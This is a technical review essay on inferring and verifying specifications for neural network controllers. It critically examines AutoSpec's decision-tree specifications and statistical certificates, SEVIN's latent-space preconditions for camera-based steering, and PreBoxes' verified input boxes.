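For throughput prediction, every five consecutive measurements form one data point. The first four are the inputs and the fifth is the outcome. AutoSpec then works in four steps:

1. Fit a decision tree to the data points with CART, a standard algorithm. CART picks the input and threshold that best separate different outcomes, splits the data there, and repeats this within each part.
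2. Follow each path from the root of the tree to a leaf. A test such as "latest throughput ≤ 25" sets an upper limit on that input, and the opposite branch sets a lower limit. Together, the limits on one path form a box.
3. Collect the data points in the box. If the outcomes are labels, the postcondition is the most common label. If they are numbers, it is the range from one standard deviation below their mean to one above.
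4. Discard any specification whose output range is too wide. In the experiments, the limit was 20% of the full range of outcomes.

CART uses Gini impurity to measure how well a split separates labels. This is the chance that two points drawn at random from the same part have different labels. When the tree predicts numbers instead of labels, CART uses the squared distance from the mean of each part. It picks the best split at each step without looking ahead, so the finished tree may not be the best possible.

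This invented example has 14 data points and two inputs, the latest throughput and the one before it. The tree first tests whether the latest throughput is at most 25 megabits per second (Mbps). If not, it applies the same test to the previous throughput.

| Latest (Mbps) | Previous (Mbps) | Recorded outcomes (Mbps) | Postcondition (Mbps) | Outcomes inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at most 25 | any | 10, 11, 12, 12, 13, 14 | 10.7 to 13.3 | 4 of 6 |
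| over 25 | at most 25 | 30, 34, 38, 42 | 31.5 to 40.5 | 2 of 4 |
| over 25 | over 25 | 50, 50, 50, 58 | 48.5 to 55.5 | 3 of 4 |

Five of the 14 outcomes violate the specifications that AutoSpec inferred from them. In the eight-step log of the first section, the postcondition listed every output that had occurred, so confidence on that log was always 1. AutoSpec allows some violations so that the range can be narrower.

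The boxes from a tree don't overlap, so an engineer needs to find only one box to see what the specifications require for a given input. This is an advantage over SpecTRA's thirty overlapping specifications for Pensieve. The advantage matters less if the tree is huge, and the depth limit of 30 that Jin and colleagues set for throughput would allow about a billion leaves.

The boxes also leave no gaps, because every possible input ends up in some leaf. An input variable that is not tested on the path to a leaf has no limits, and the outermost boxes extend to infinity. The first box in the example includes a previous throughput of a million Mbps. Before giving such a box to a verifier, an engineer should restrict it to realistic values. Otherwise the network will usually fail verification, because the output of a network with ReLU activations, the most common kind, is piecewise linear and leaves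 any fixed range far from the data unless it is flat there.

### The grid and k-means baselines

Jin and colleagues compare the tree with two simpler ways of drawing boxes. All three methods use the same rule for the postcondition.

The grid method divides the range of each input into ten equal parts and turns every cell that contains data into a specification. The grid has 10,000 cells with four inputs but 10⁷⁸ with 78, and in the larger case the method hadn't finished after six hours on a 64-core processor.

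K-means sorts the data points into a chosen number of clusters by the similarity of their inputs, and the method then draws the tightest box around each cluster. K-means handles many inputs easily but ignores outcomes when forming clusters, so one box can contain points with very different outcomes. SpecTRA also clusters, but only after selecting cells by their outputs.

### Results on four datasets

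Jin and colleagues used 60% of each dataset to generate specifications, 10% to tune settings such as the depth of the tree, and 30% to test the result. They score a specification set with measures borrowed from classification:

> precision = covered points whose outcome satisfies every postcondition that applies ÷ covered points
>
> recall = covered points whose outcome satisfies every postcondition that applies ÷ (those points + points outside every box)
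>
> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the same as confidence, except that it uses the recorded outcome instead of the network's output, so it evaluates the specifications independently of any network. Recall is similar to support but excludes violations. For example, the handwritten throughput specifications have a support of 41.5% and a recall of 38.9%.

| Task | Inputs | Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
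|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy spiral | 2 | Grid | 94.94 | 98.83 | 96.85 |
| | | K-means | 93.88 | 87.08 | 90.36 |
| | | AutoSpec | 99.26 | 100.00 | 99.63 |
| Throughput prediction | 4 | Handwritten | 89.62 | 38.86 | 54.22 |
| | | Grid | 77.60 | 99.48 | 87.19 |
| | | K-means | 69.64 | 99.85 | 82.05 |
| | | AutoSpec | 71.89 | 99.97 | 83.63 |
| Intrusion detection | 78 | K-means | 88.98 | 98.97 | 93.71 |
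| | | AutoSpec | 99.96 | 100.00 | 99.98 |
| Beam management | 4,096 | K-means | 38.05 | 10.65 | 16.65 |
| | | AutoSpec | 43.22 | 100.00 | 60.36 |

The spiral is an artificial set of points in three classes. Intrusion detection assigns one of nine labels, such as "benign" or a type of attack, to a flow of network traffic. Beam management takes 4,096 values of a received radio signal and identifies which beam the transmitter used.

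The grid does better than AutoSpec on throughput prediction, the task closest to a controller's inputs. It gets 42,881 more of the 791,904 test points right, and its F1 score is 3.6 points higher. AutoSpec does better on the other three tasks, and the grid couldn't produce any specifications for two of them.

The revised paper reports AutoSpec's advantage in F1 over the best baseline as 73% in the abstract and as an average of 68% in the results. The table gives an average of 67%, and nearly all of it comes from beam management, where AutoSpec's score is 3.6 times that of k-means. The average advantage across the other three tasks is less than 2%.

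Even the large gain on beam management is hard to count as a success, because a precision of 43% means that the specification gives the wrong beam more often than the right one. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that performance degrades with so many inputs. The tree for this task had a maximum depth of 70, so each path tests at most 70 of the 4,096 inputs and leaves at least 4,026 unconstrained. For the specification to hold, a network would have to give the same answer for every combination of values of those unconstrained inputs.

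AutoSpec's recall is also a poor measure of the quality of its specifications, because a decision tree covers the whole input space by construction. Recall can fall only when AutoSpec discards wide output ranges, which presumably explains the 183 uncovered throughput points. For classification, a single box that covers every input and requires the most common label would also have a recall of 100%. If that label has a share s of the data, the F1 score is 2s ÷ (1 + s). If 80% of the traffic in an intrusion dataset were harmless, the specification "always answer benign" would have an F1 score of 89%, although it forbids the detection of any attack.

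#### What changed between the two versions

In the first version, AutoSpec had a precision of 98.45% and an F1 score of 99.22% on throughput prediction. The grid scored 87.86%, k-means 84.14% and the handwritten set 59.88%. In the revision, AutoSpec lost almost 16 points and fell behind the grid, which lost 0.7. K-means lost 2.1 points and the handwritten set 5.7.

Jin and colleagues originally used 90% of the data for generation and 10% for evaluation, and limited output ranges to 10% of the full range. Changing these settings should have affected the baselines as well, so the score probably changed because of how they grew or tested the tree. The revised score is safer to rely on.

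AutoSpec's lead over handwritten specifications shrank from 39 percentage points in the first version to 29 in the revision. The headline improvement nevertheless rose from 39% to 53%, because the first version reports the difference in percentage points and the revision reports it relative to the handwritten score.

### The handwritten throughput specifications

The handwritten set uses two principles. If the last four measurements rise or fall steadily, the next one should continue the trend, and if they are stable, the next one should stay at the same level. To write the specifications, Jin and colleagues divided throughput into ten equal bands, numbered 0 to 9, and, from all combinations of four bands, kept those that fit a principle. They used linear regression to extend the rising and falling ones.

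| Kind | Last four bands | Required next band |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Rising | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 8 |
| Rising | 0, 1, 2, 6 | 7 |
| Falling | 9, 7, 5, 3 | 1 |
| Falling | 5, 4, 1, 0 | 0 |

The upper limit of band 9 is the highest throughput in the data, which the paper gives as 919,264 Mbps. That is almost a terabit per second, far more than a mobile base station carries, so the unit is probably wrong, but this doesn't affect the bands.

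Of the 10,000 possible combinations, 210 rise at every step, 210 fall at every step, and 10 stay constant. If a trend must be strict, as it is in all the printed examples, the handwritten set covers only 4.3% of the combinations. Those combinations contain 41.5% of the test points, presumably because a connection often stays in one band for a while.

The handwritten specifications have higher precision than AutoSpec's, at 89.62% against 71.89%, but the two percentages are measured on different data points. The expert wrote rules only for histories with an obvious continuation. AutoSpec also has to predict what follows irregular histories, and the published figures don't separate its precision on the two kinds.

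The expert-written specifications were also a weak baseline. An expert could have covered every remaining history by adding one more principle, such as expecting the next measurement to stay in the same band as the last one. That might have been less accurate than the tree, but it would have solved the recall problem. The case for automatic inference is much stronger for intrusion detection and beam management, where the experts couldn't write any specifications because the inputs were too many and too complicated.

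Jin and colleagues argue that experts learn from data too, since they base their rules on what they have seen a system do. This is true, but an expert also has a reason for a rule about a steady trend, and that reason applies to connections outside the dataset. A leaf of the tree contains only what followed similar histories in these recordings.

### Why a finer box can score lower

Precision on throughput prediction depends heavily on the rule for the postcondition. If outcomes follow a bell curve, about 68% of them lie within one standard deviation of the mean. A better tree produces boxes whose outcomes are closer together, but the standard deviation also shrinks, so about a third of the outcomes still fall outside. AutoSpec's 72% and k-means' 70% are close to what the rule alone would produce, assuming that Jin and colleagues applied it to the scored specifications and not only to the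 ten bands.

A coarse box can have higher precision than the finer boxes that replace it. Suppose a box contains 100 outcomes, 90 clustered around 10 Mbps and 10 around 50 Mbps, with each group normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The overall mean is 14 and the standard deviation is about 12, so the postcondition allows roughly 2 to 26 Mbps, and about 90% of the outcomes satisfy it. If a tree separates the two groups, the new postconditions are 9 to 11 and 49 to 51 Mbps. An engineer can use these to predict the next measurement much more closely, but precision falls to about 68%.

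The narrower ranges don't raise the F1 score, because width affects it only when a specification exceeds the 20% limit. The grid's higher score on throughput prediction may therefore partly reflect wider postconditions. Reporting the average width next to precision and recall would show whether it does.

A range can be a sensible requirement for a network even if many real outcomes fall outside it. Engineers usually train a forecasting network to minimise squared error, which pushes its output towards the average outcome for each input, so its forecasts should stay close to that average even though individual measurements scatter around it. In the first box of the small example, a network that always forecasts 12 satisfies the postcondition, although two of the six real outcomes violate it.

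This defence works only for numbers. For labels, a precision of 43% means that the network would have to give the wrong answer most of the time to comply.

### Counterexamples in a small network

Jin and colleagues trained a network with four layers of 4, 10, 5 and 1 neurons on the throughput data and checked it with auto_LiRPA, a library that computes bounds on a network's outputs. In one counterexample, the four past measurements rise steadily and under the specification the next value should be higher still, but the network forecasts a sharp drop. In another, the measurements fall and the network forecasts a rise. Jin and colleagues regard both as vulnerabilities.

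These cases are easier to judge than the Pensieve counterexamples. The network has only four inputs and the precondition covers them all, so nothing relevant is missing. Any four throughputs of plausible size could occur in sequence. Predicting a sharp drop after a steady rise looks like a mistake even to someone who has never seen the specification, and an engineer can check what followed similar histories in the data.

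Both counterexamples contradict the expert's principle that trends continue, so handwritten specifications for the same histories could have exposed them. A fault that no expert would have thought to look for would be better evidence for AutoSpec. The network is also tiny, and one of realistic size might not make the same mistakes.

A tree's specifications give an answer for every input, so together they form a predictor, and checking a network against them tests whether two predictors agree. Jin and colleagues justify using decision trees by noting that they can match neural networks on some tasks. For intrusion detection, the tree is right 99.96% of the time, so an engineer might reasonably deploy it instead of the network. When a tree is often wrong, a disagreement with the network doesn't show which of the two made the mistake.

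The tree can at least be reused for other networks, because AutoSpec's boxes apply to any predictor with the same inputs. An earlier approach mined specifications from a network's activation patterns, which record which neurons are active for a given input. Jin and colleagues object that such patterns depend on a fixed architecture, and Chaudhary and colleagues add that domain experts can judge input-output specifications more easily than activation patterns.

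### The accuracy certificate

The revised paper adds a statistical certificate that gives a lower bound on each specification's accuracy on new data. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ.

For one specification and N data points, let Zᵢ be 1 if point i lies in the box and its outcome violates the postcondition, and 0 otherwise. Let p be the true probability that Zᵢ = 1, and p̂ the fraction of the N points with Zᵢ = 1. The measured accuracy is 1 − p̂ and the true accuracy is 1 − p.

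How far can p exceed p̂? If the points are independent, Markov's inequality gives, for any t > 0,

> P(p − p̂ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−tNε) × (E[e^(t(p − Z))])^N

The variable p − Z has a mean of zero and stays within an interval of length 1. Hoeffding's lemma says that the expectation is then at most e^(t²/8), so the right-hand side is at most e^(−tNε + Nt²/8). This is smallest at t = 4ε, which gives Hoeffding's inequality:

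> P(p − p̂ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2Nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the margin:

> ε = √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2N)

The true accuracy is at least the measured accuracy minus ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For N = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, ε = √(2.996 ÷ 100,000) = 0.00547, or 0.547 percentage points. A specification with a measured accuracy of 99% would be certified as at least about 98.45% accurate.

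### Accuracy inside the box

The certificate concerns the joint event that a point is in the box and its outcome is wrong, so every point outside the box counts as correct.

Suppose a box contains 50 of the 50,000 points and its postcondition is wrong for all 50. Then p̂ is 50 ÷ 50,000, or 0.1%, and the measured accuracy is 99.9%. After subtracting the margin, the certificate still guarantees an accuracy of about 99.35%. If all 50,000 points were divided among 1,000 such boxes, each box would have a certificate of about 99.35%, even though the postconditions would be wrong for every point.

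An engineer who reads a specification wants to know how often the postcondition is right when the precondition holds. For that, only the points in the box count. If n points fall in a box that was fixed beforehand, their outcomes are n independent draws from the distribution inside it, and the same inequality applies with n in place of N:

> ε = √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n)

For n = 50 and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(2.996 ÷ 100) = 0.173, or about 17 percentage points. This is more than thirty times the joint margin because the box contains only a thousandth of the data.

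This limit can fail for one box in twenty, so a set of 1,000 boxes would probably include several failures. By the union bound, dividing δ by the number of boxes makes all the limits hold at once with 95% probability. With δ = 0.05 ÷ 1,000, the margin for 50 data points grows to about 31 percentage points.

The following table applies the three calculations to a box with 50 of 50,000 points:

| Correct outcomes in the box | Joint certificate | Accuracy inside the box, one box | Accuracy inside the box, 1,000 boxes at once |
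|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 50 | 99.45% | 82.7% | 68.5% |
| 45 of 50 | 99.44% | 72.7% | 58.5% |
| 25 of 50 | 99.40% | 32.7% | 18.5% |
| 0 of 50 | 99.35% | 0% | 0% |

The joint certificate barely changes between a perfect specification and a useless one. The conditional limits separate them clearly but are much lower. They are lower partly because Hoeffding's inequality is conservative. An exact binomial calculation gives 94.2% for a single box with 50 correct outcomes out of 50. Most of the loss is unavoidable because 50 data points contain little information. A Hoeffding margin of one percentage point for 1,000 boxes at once would require about 49,500 data points in each box.

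The joint figure limits how often a specification will be wrong across all the inputs a system receives, which is useful to an operator who wants few false alarms in total. But Jin and colleagues propose to guard against wrong specifications by keeping only those with a high probability of being correct, and the joint figure is a poor filter for that. With a threshold of 99%, the filter would keep the box that is wrong for all 50 of its points. It would remove a box that is right for 98% of its 20,000 points, since that box would have 400 errors and a certificate of 98.65%.

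### Certifying with the data that drew the boxes

Hoeffding's inequality requires the specification to be fixed before anyone looks at the N points. AutoSpec computes the certificate from its generation data, which it has already used to choose the thresholds and the postconditions. The tree picks thresholds that make the outcomes in each leaf agree, and the most common label fits those outcomes best. The measured accuracy is therefore too high on average, and the inequality doesn't correct for this.

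If every outcome were a coin flip, the most common label in a leaf with three points would still fit 75% of them on average. A tree that kept splitting until each leaf contained a single point would fit all the labels perfectly. The formula applied to the whole set with N = 50,000 would then guarantee an accuracy of 99.45%, while the accuracy on new coin flips would be 50%, the most any specification could achieve.

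The depth limit and the tuning data reduce such overfitting but don't restore the assumption. Computing the certificate on data not used to build or choose the tree would restore it.

Jin and colleagues set aside 60% of the spiral dataset's 900 points for generation (540) and 30% for testing (270). The counts in their results add up to 540, the size of the generation set rather than the test set. They may have used a larger dataset than they describe, but the spiral scores are weak evidence of accuracy on new points until someone explains the difference.

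### A perfect pass rate with 72% precision

Jin and colleagues checked the certificates on test data. For each specification, they drew 100 random subsets, each a tenth the size of the test set, and measured the joint accuracy on each. A specification passes if its accuracy reaches the certified limit in at least a fraction 1 − δ of the subsets. The pass rate is the share of specifications that pass.

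AutoSpec's pass rate is 100% on all four datasets, which Jin and colleagues take as evidence that the certificates are reliable in practice, but its precision on throughput prediction is 72%. Both figures can hold because a pass means only that the accuracy is at least the certified value, and the certified accuracy counts all points outside the box as correct.

A rough calculation shows how easy the test is to pass. If the throughput tree has 1,000 leaves of equal size, each leaf gets about 79 of the roughly 79,190 points in a subset, and at a precision of 72% about 22 of them are wrong. The generation data should contain about 1.58 million points, for which the margin at δ = 0.05 is 0.097 percentage points, or 77 points of the subset. If a leaf had the same error rate on the generation data, it would fail only with more than 99 errors in the subset, so it would pass even if it were wrong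 about all 79 of its points.

The other methods' pass rates fit this explanation. On beam management, k-means has a precision of 38% but a pass rate of 99.62%. The lowest pass rate in the comparison is 97.15%, for k-means on throughput prediction, so the pass rate does little to distinguish good specifications from bad ones.

The test results do support a more useful certificate for the throughput set as a whole. AutoSpec's specifications cover 791,721 test points and are right for 71.89% of them. With that many test points, the conditional margin is 0.14 percentage points, so the average accuracy on covered inputs would be at least 71.7% with 95% probability. This calculation still assumes that the test points are independent, but neighbouring ones share up to four of their five measurements. It also applies only to connections like those in the dataset, a restriction that Jin and colleagues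 state for their own certificates.

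## Driving from camera images: preconditions in a compressed input space

A controller that steers a car from a camera image has thousands of inputs, one for each pixel, and a box over pixels makes a poor precondition. Suppose an engineer lets each of the 5,120 brightness values in a recorded 80-by-64-pixel image vary by 2%. The resulting box contains little besides slightly noisy copies of that image. Even the next frame of the same drive lies outside it, because the lane marking has shifted slightly and the pixels along its edge have gone from dark to bright. A box that includes both frames must let each of those pixels take any brightness in between, independently of its neighbours. Once the box includes a few hundred frames, nearly every image in it looks like static.

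Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, faced the same problem with an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. Their precondition would have had to define every pixel pattern that looks like a runway. They note that most verification research considers only small amounts of noise around a given image, which misses changes such as different lighting or skid marks. Inferring boxes from data is also harder with many inputs, as AutoSpec's precision of 43% at 4,096 inputs showed.

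In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) present SEVIN, a method in which they first compress the images and then write the preconditions in the compressed space.

### Eight numbers per image

In the CARLA driving simulator, an autopilot drove a car around a custom track while the researchers recorded the front camera's images and the steering values. They reduced each image to 80 by 64 grayscale pixels and kept little more than the lane markings. They used 70% of the data to train the controllers and an autoencoder, and the other 30% for validation. The paper doesn't give the number of images.

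An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder E compresses an image x into a short list of numbers z, here eight, and the decoder D turns those numbers back into an image, x̂ = D(E(x)). SEVIN uses a variational autoencoder, whose training also pushes the compressed points towards a chosen distribution, in this case a mixture of 16 bell curves. Training minimises

> mean squared pixel error between x and x̂ + 0.01 × distance of the compressed points from the mixture.

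The second term makes nearby points likely to decode to similar images, so a region of the compressed space corresponds to a set of similar road scenes.

### A region for each range of steering values

SEVIN groups the compressed points by ranges of the steering value that belongs to each image. In each group, it drops the points more than two standard deviations from the mean and takes the convex hull of the rest. The convex hull is the smallest region that contains all the remaining points and the straight line between any two points in the region. In two dimensions, it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points.

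The result is a convex polytope, a region with flat sides, like a polygon in two dimensions. A box is one kind of polytope, but others can have slanted sides that follow a diagonal border. SEVIN can then move the surface outwards by a small distance to allow for slight variations. The paper's two-dimensional example uses 1,000 points and a distance of 0.05.

It is unclear where the points come from. The text describes drawing them at random from the mixture, but the formula uses encoded images. The formula is easier to make sense of, because a randomly drawn point has no recorded steering value.

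The polytope also contains the space between the points, as a box does. Suppose that three images of gentle left bends have the compressed coordinates (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 4), and an image of a straight road has (2, 1). The straight road lies inside the triangle, so the specification for gentle left bends requires the controller to steer left there. Parameshwaran and Wang's lemma would rule this out, because it states that every point in a polytope decodes to an image that matches an action in the right range. To prove it, they say only that a mixture of points from one group must belong to that group, which doesn't follow. They don't report how many recorded images fall inside a polytope but have a steering value outside its range, a count that would test the lemma.

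### The five specifications

To check a polytope C, SEVIN joins the decoder to the controller F:

> H(z) = F(D(z))

The joined network takes eight numbers and returns a steering value, so a verifier can treat it like any other controller with few inputs. The precondition is the polytope, and the postcondition is a range of steering values.

Parameshwaran and Wang wrote two safety specifications and three performance specifications. Negative values steer left.

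| Specification | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Safety 1 | Where the road calls for steering left, never steer right | for all z in C₋: H(z) ≤ 0 |
| Safety 2 | Where the road calls for steering right, never steer left | for all z in C₊: H(z) ≥ 0 |
| Performance 1 | On left bends of a certain sharpness, steer left by a matching amount | for all z in C[−0.4, −0.1]: −0.4 ≤ H(z) ≤ −0.1 |
| Performance 2 | On nearly straight road, steer nearly straight | for all z in C[−0.1, 0.1]: −0.1 ≤ H(z) ≤ 0.1 |
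| Performance 3 | On right bends of a certain sharpness, steer right by a matching amount | for all z in C[0.1, 0.4]: 0.1 ≤ H(z) ≤ 0.4 |

The safety specifications are weak. A controller that barely turns the wheel on a sharp left bend satisfies the first one but leaves the road. The performance specifications would rule this out on moderate bends, but none of them applies beyond a steering value of 0.4 in either direction. All five specifications concern single decisions, so even proving them all wouldn't establish that the car stays in its lane. Parameshwaran and Wang leave the closed loop to future work.

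### Results on clean and disturbed images

They tested two controllers, NvidiaNet and the larger ResNet18, with the verifier α,β-CROWN. They also trained separate autoencoders on images with altered brightness or vertical motion blur, and built new polytopes from them. The table gives the number of specifications proven out of five:

| Images | NvidiaNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 | 5 |
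| Brightness 80–120% | 4 | 5 |
| Brightness 60–140% | 4 | 5 |
| Brightness 50–150% | not reported | 3 |
| Blur over 1–2 pixels | 5 | 5 |
| Blur over 3–4 pixels | 4 | 5 |
| Blur over 5–6 pixels | not reported | 5 |

In total, the tool verified the specifications in all 10 cases on clean images and in 45 of 50 on disturbed ones. All five failures concern steering right. Four involve the third performance specification and one involves the second safety specification. A car that laps a track in one direction turns one way more often than the other, so the recordings may have contained too few right-hand bends, but the paper doesn't discuss this. The paper counts a specification as unsatisfied whenever the tool can't verify it, so some failures may not come with a counterexample.

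The reported results changed between versions. The first version, *Scalable and Explainable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), listed 12 failures in the same 50 checks. Two of the failures that later disappeared had exactly the same running times as two brightness results, so they may have been copying errors. The current version's text still describes ResNet18 as failing under the strongest blur, although its table lists all five specifications as proven.

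All but one of the proofs took less than a second. Parameshwaran and Wang also verified the two safety specifications directly on pixels, for images with altered brightness, which took 3 to 5 seconds, or about 7 to 11 times as long. They attribute the speedup to the smaller number of inputs, 8 instead of 5,120. However, the two methods cover different sets of images, and the comparison leaves out the time to train the autoencoder.

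### How much of the road the regions cover

A proof over a tiny region is easy to get, and there are signs that these regions are small. The rule that drops points more than two standard deviations from the mean sounds generous, because in one dimension about 95% of a bell curve lies within that distance. In eight dimensions, a point can be far from the mean in any of eight directions. If the points in a group follow a round bell curve, and the standard deviation is the one along each direction, the share within two standard deviations of the mean is

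> 1 − e⁻² × (1 + 2 + 2²/2 + 2³/6) ≈ 0.14.

Under these assumptions, SEVIN would discard about 86% of the points before drawing the polytope.

The successful proofs also suggest gaps between the regions. The first two performance specifications both hold on clean images, so the controller's output must be exactly −0.1 wherever their polytopes overlap. This is very unlikely for a network with a real-valued output, so the two polytopes must be practically separate. But images with steering values of −0.09 and −0.11 look much alike, so many such borderline images probably lie outside both.

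The fast proofs are consistent with a small region. Bounds get looser with each layer, and the joined network has the layers of both the decoder and the controller, so α,β-CROWN would probably have needed a lot of splitting to cover a large region.

The set's support on the recorded images would settle the question, but Parameshwaran and Wang don't report it.

### Recorded steering or the controller's own

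The meaning of a proof also depends on which steering values are used to group the images. The paper mostly describes them as the recorded values, so the autopilot is the reference algorithm and the specifications require the controller to imitate it. Since the controller learned from the same recordings, a proof would mainly confirm that it had learned them well.

But the paper's formula puts an image in a group when the controller's own output for it, F(x), lies in the group's range. The specifications would then describe only what the controller does. If it steered right on an image of a left-hand bend, that image would join the group for steering right. The verifier would check only whether the controller stays consistent between recorded images. For disturbed images, Parameshwaran and Wang state that the change in brightness or blur doesn't affect the action to be taken, which fits better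 with grouping images by the recorded values.

Even with recorded values, the log presumably contains few images of a car drifting towards the edge, where correct steering matters most, because an autopilot that keeps to its lane rarely gets there. A controller that makes small mistakes will reach such positions, and the polytopes may not include them.

### From decoded images to camera images

SEVIN's proofs cover the images that the decoder produces from points in a polytope. A camera image almost never matches a decoded image exactly, so a further argument has to connect the two. Parameshwaran and Wang assume that compressing and decoding an image x changes the controller's output by at most a small amount ε:

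> |F(x̂) − F(x)| ≤ ε

Suppose that x compresses to a point in the polytope and that the verifier has proven H(z) to lie between a and b there. The controller's output for the decoded image, F(x̂), is H(E(x)), so it lies between a and b. The output for the camera image differs from it by at most ε, which gives

> a − ε ≤ F(x) ≤ b + ε.

With a range of 0.1 to 0.4 and ε = 0.004, the controller would steer between 0.096 and 0.404 on the camera image. This bound would be useful because a car could also check while driving whether the current image compresses to a point in the polytope.

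The paper aims for an ε of about 1% of the controller's output but doesn't report the value it reached. That target is hard to meet on straight roads, where steering values are small. A steering value of 0.3 allows an error of 0.003, but a value of 0.01 allows only 0.0001. The paper calls ε measurable, and it could have been measured on the 30% of images set aside for validation. The paper shows a few decoded images next to the originals but gives no reconstruction error, and it names a better decoder as future work.

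Average pixel error alone wouldn't be enough to check the decoder. An object ten pixels in size fills 0.2% of the image, so leaving it out adds little to the average error. If the decoder does leave it out, the proof doesn't cover how the controller reacts to the object. Comparing F(x) with F(x̂) would reveal the problem, but only if the test images include such objects.

Other researchers have measured the distance between real and generated images directly. Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find, for each of 10,000 training images, the closest image their generator could produce, then computed the share of images within a given distance. This exposed a generator that missed large parts of the runway's dashed centre line. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, defined a similar measure and searched for the closest image by gradient descent.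 They note that it can also be computed on test data, which is the better check because a generator may reproduce its training images but fail on new ones.

To extend a proof about generated images to every camera image, an engineer needs a limit on the difference between the two that holds for all camera images. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) assumes that for every state and every condition such as lighting, the generator can produce an image within a fixed distance of the real one. The controller must also tolerate a change of that size. A finite set of test images can refute the assumption but can't prove it.

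### Regions that a reader can interpret

SEVIN's polytopes are also hard to read. The sides of a polytope in eight learned dimensions have no meaning that an engineer could dispute, unlike the limits of a box. The engineer knows only that the region came from images with steering values between 0.1 and 0.4, but can decode some of its points into images.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, make a similar objection to generators whose inputs have no physical meaning, because people can't tell which conditions a guarantee over a set of such inputs covers. Their own generator takes the car's state and a few physical quantities, such as the lighting, each within an interval. The precondition is therefore a box again, and people can understand each of its bounds.

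They tested the generator on a car in CARLA that must brake before it hits a stationary obstacle. On colour images held out of training, it scored 0.823 for structural similarity, where 1 means identical, while an earlier, much larger generator scored 0.489. They concede that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera.

Their proofs cover the closed loop, which takes far more computation. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. After 550 hours on a graphics processor, they had proven 4,677 cells safe and found a crash from 3,498, while 1,825 remained open. For a simpler version with grey images, they resolved every cell in 1,043 hours, whereas the method in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2025) had left 38% open. But the grey version used the earlier researchers' generator, which had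 a structural similarity of only 0.449, so these complete results apply to images that only loosely resemble the camera's.

Akinwande and colleagues also need more than a log of images and actions. Their simulator records the distance, speed and lighting for every image, and people choose the ranges and the requirement that the car stop in time. Perception contracts, which limit the error in a network's state estimate instead of modelling the images, also need the true state. SEVIN can work from recorded images and steering values alone.

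## Conditions computed with a verifier instead of from logs

In the cases so far, researchers inferred a specification from recorded data, then ran a verifier and often found that the specification was false. Researchers can also use a verifier during the search and keep only the conditions it proves. Unlike inference from logs, this requires access to the network. Proving statements about the closed loop also requires a model of the system that the network controls.

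### Working back from a postcondition

SpecTRA's boxes are often too large, because they can enclose inputs for which the postcondition fails. Liu, Liu and Chen (2024), in *Synthesizing Boxes Preconditions for Deep Neural Networks*, present PreBoxes, a tool whose boxes can only be too small. The user supplies a network, a postcondition and a large box of possible inputs. The exact precondition is the set of all inputs in that box for which the network's output satisfies the postcondition. Computing it takes time that grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so PreBoxes looks for boxes that lie entirely inside it and fill as much of it as possible:

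1. Add layers to the network that turn its output into one number, positive if the postcondition holds and negative if it fails.
2. Cut the range of possible inputs into a grid of small boxes.
3. Run the network on points along the edges of each small box, and drop the box if any of these points violates the postcondition.
4. Merge neighbouring boxes that remain, to save verifier calls.
5. Pass the merged boxes to α,β-CROWN, largest first, and keep those it proves. If a box fails, try the smaller candidates inside it.
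6. Sample points in each box that failed. If enough of them satisfy the postcondition, cut the box again and return to step 3. If the verifier found a counterexample, the new cuts enclose it in a small box of its own. If the verifier gave no answer, the cuts are evenly spaced.

In an invented example, a streaming network's only input is a buffer level between 4 and 20 seconds, and the postcondition is that the bitrate is 300 or 750 kbps. The network complies from 4 to 13 seconds, except between 9 and 9.4 seconds, where it outputs 1850 kbps. With the range divided into four equal parts, the network complies at the endpoints 4, 8 and 12 seconds but not at 16 or 20, so the parts from 4 to 8 and from 8 to 12 remain, and PreBoxes merges them. The verifier finds a counterexample in the merged box at 9.2 seconds, then proves the smaller box from 4 to 8. In the next round, PreBoxes cuts out 0.3 seconds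 on each side of the counterexample, and the verifier proves the boxes from 4 to 8.9 and from 9.5 to 12.

These boxes cover 7.4 of the 8.6 seconds for which the network complies, or 86%. The stretch from 12 to 13 seconds is missing because the network doesn't comply at 16 seconds, the other end of that part. The fault at 9.2 seconds could easily have been absent from a log, since only steps within a 0.4-second window would reveal it.

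Liu and colleagues tested PreBoxes on more than 20 neural networks. One, CartPole, is a small controller that pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Others output advice for avoiding collisions between aircraft (ACAS Xu) or estimate how many rows a database query will return.

| Network | Neurons | Inputs | Share of the exact precondition found | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, wide input range | 128 | 4 | 78–81% | 16–21 s |
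| CartPole, narrow input range | 128 | 4 | 34–60% | 20–81 s |
| ACAS Xu, simple postconditions | 300 | 5 | 5–34% | limit of 10 min |
| ACAS Xu, compound postconditions | 300 | 5 | 1–47% | limit of 1 h |
| Database, single network | 1,024–2,048 | 4–6 | 93–99.9% | 9 s to 3 min |
| Database, dual network | 1,024–2,048 | 4–6 | 55–70% | 2.5–30 min |

The boxes come with proofs, but the shares are estimated from random samples. An earlier tool that computes polytopes instead of boxes found nothing for CartPole's wide range in more than 35 minutes. It did better than PreBoxes on the narrow range, with a share of 75% for both postconditions in the same time.

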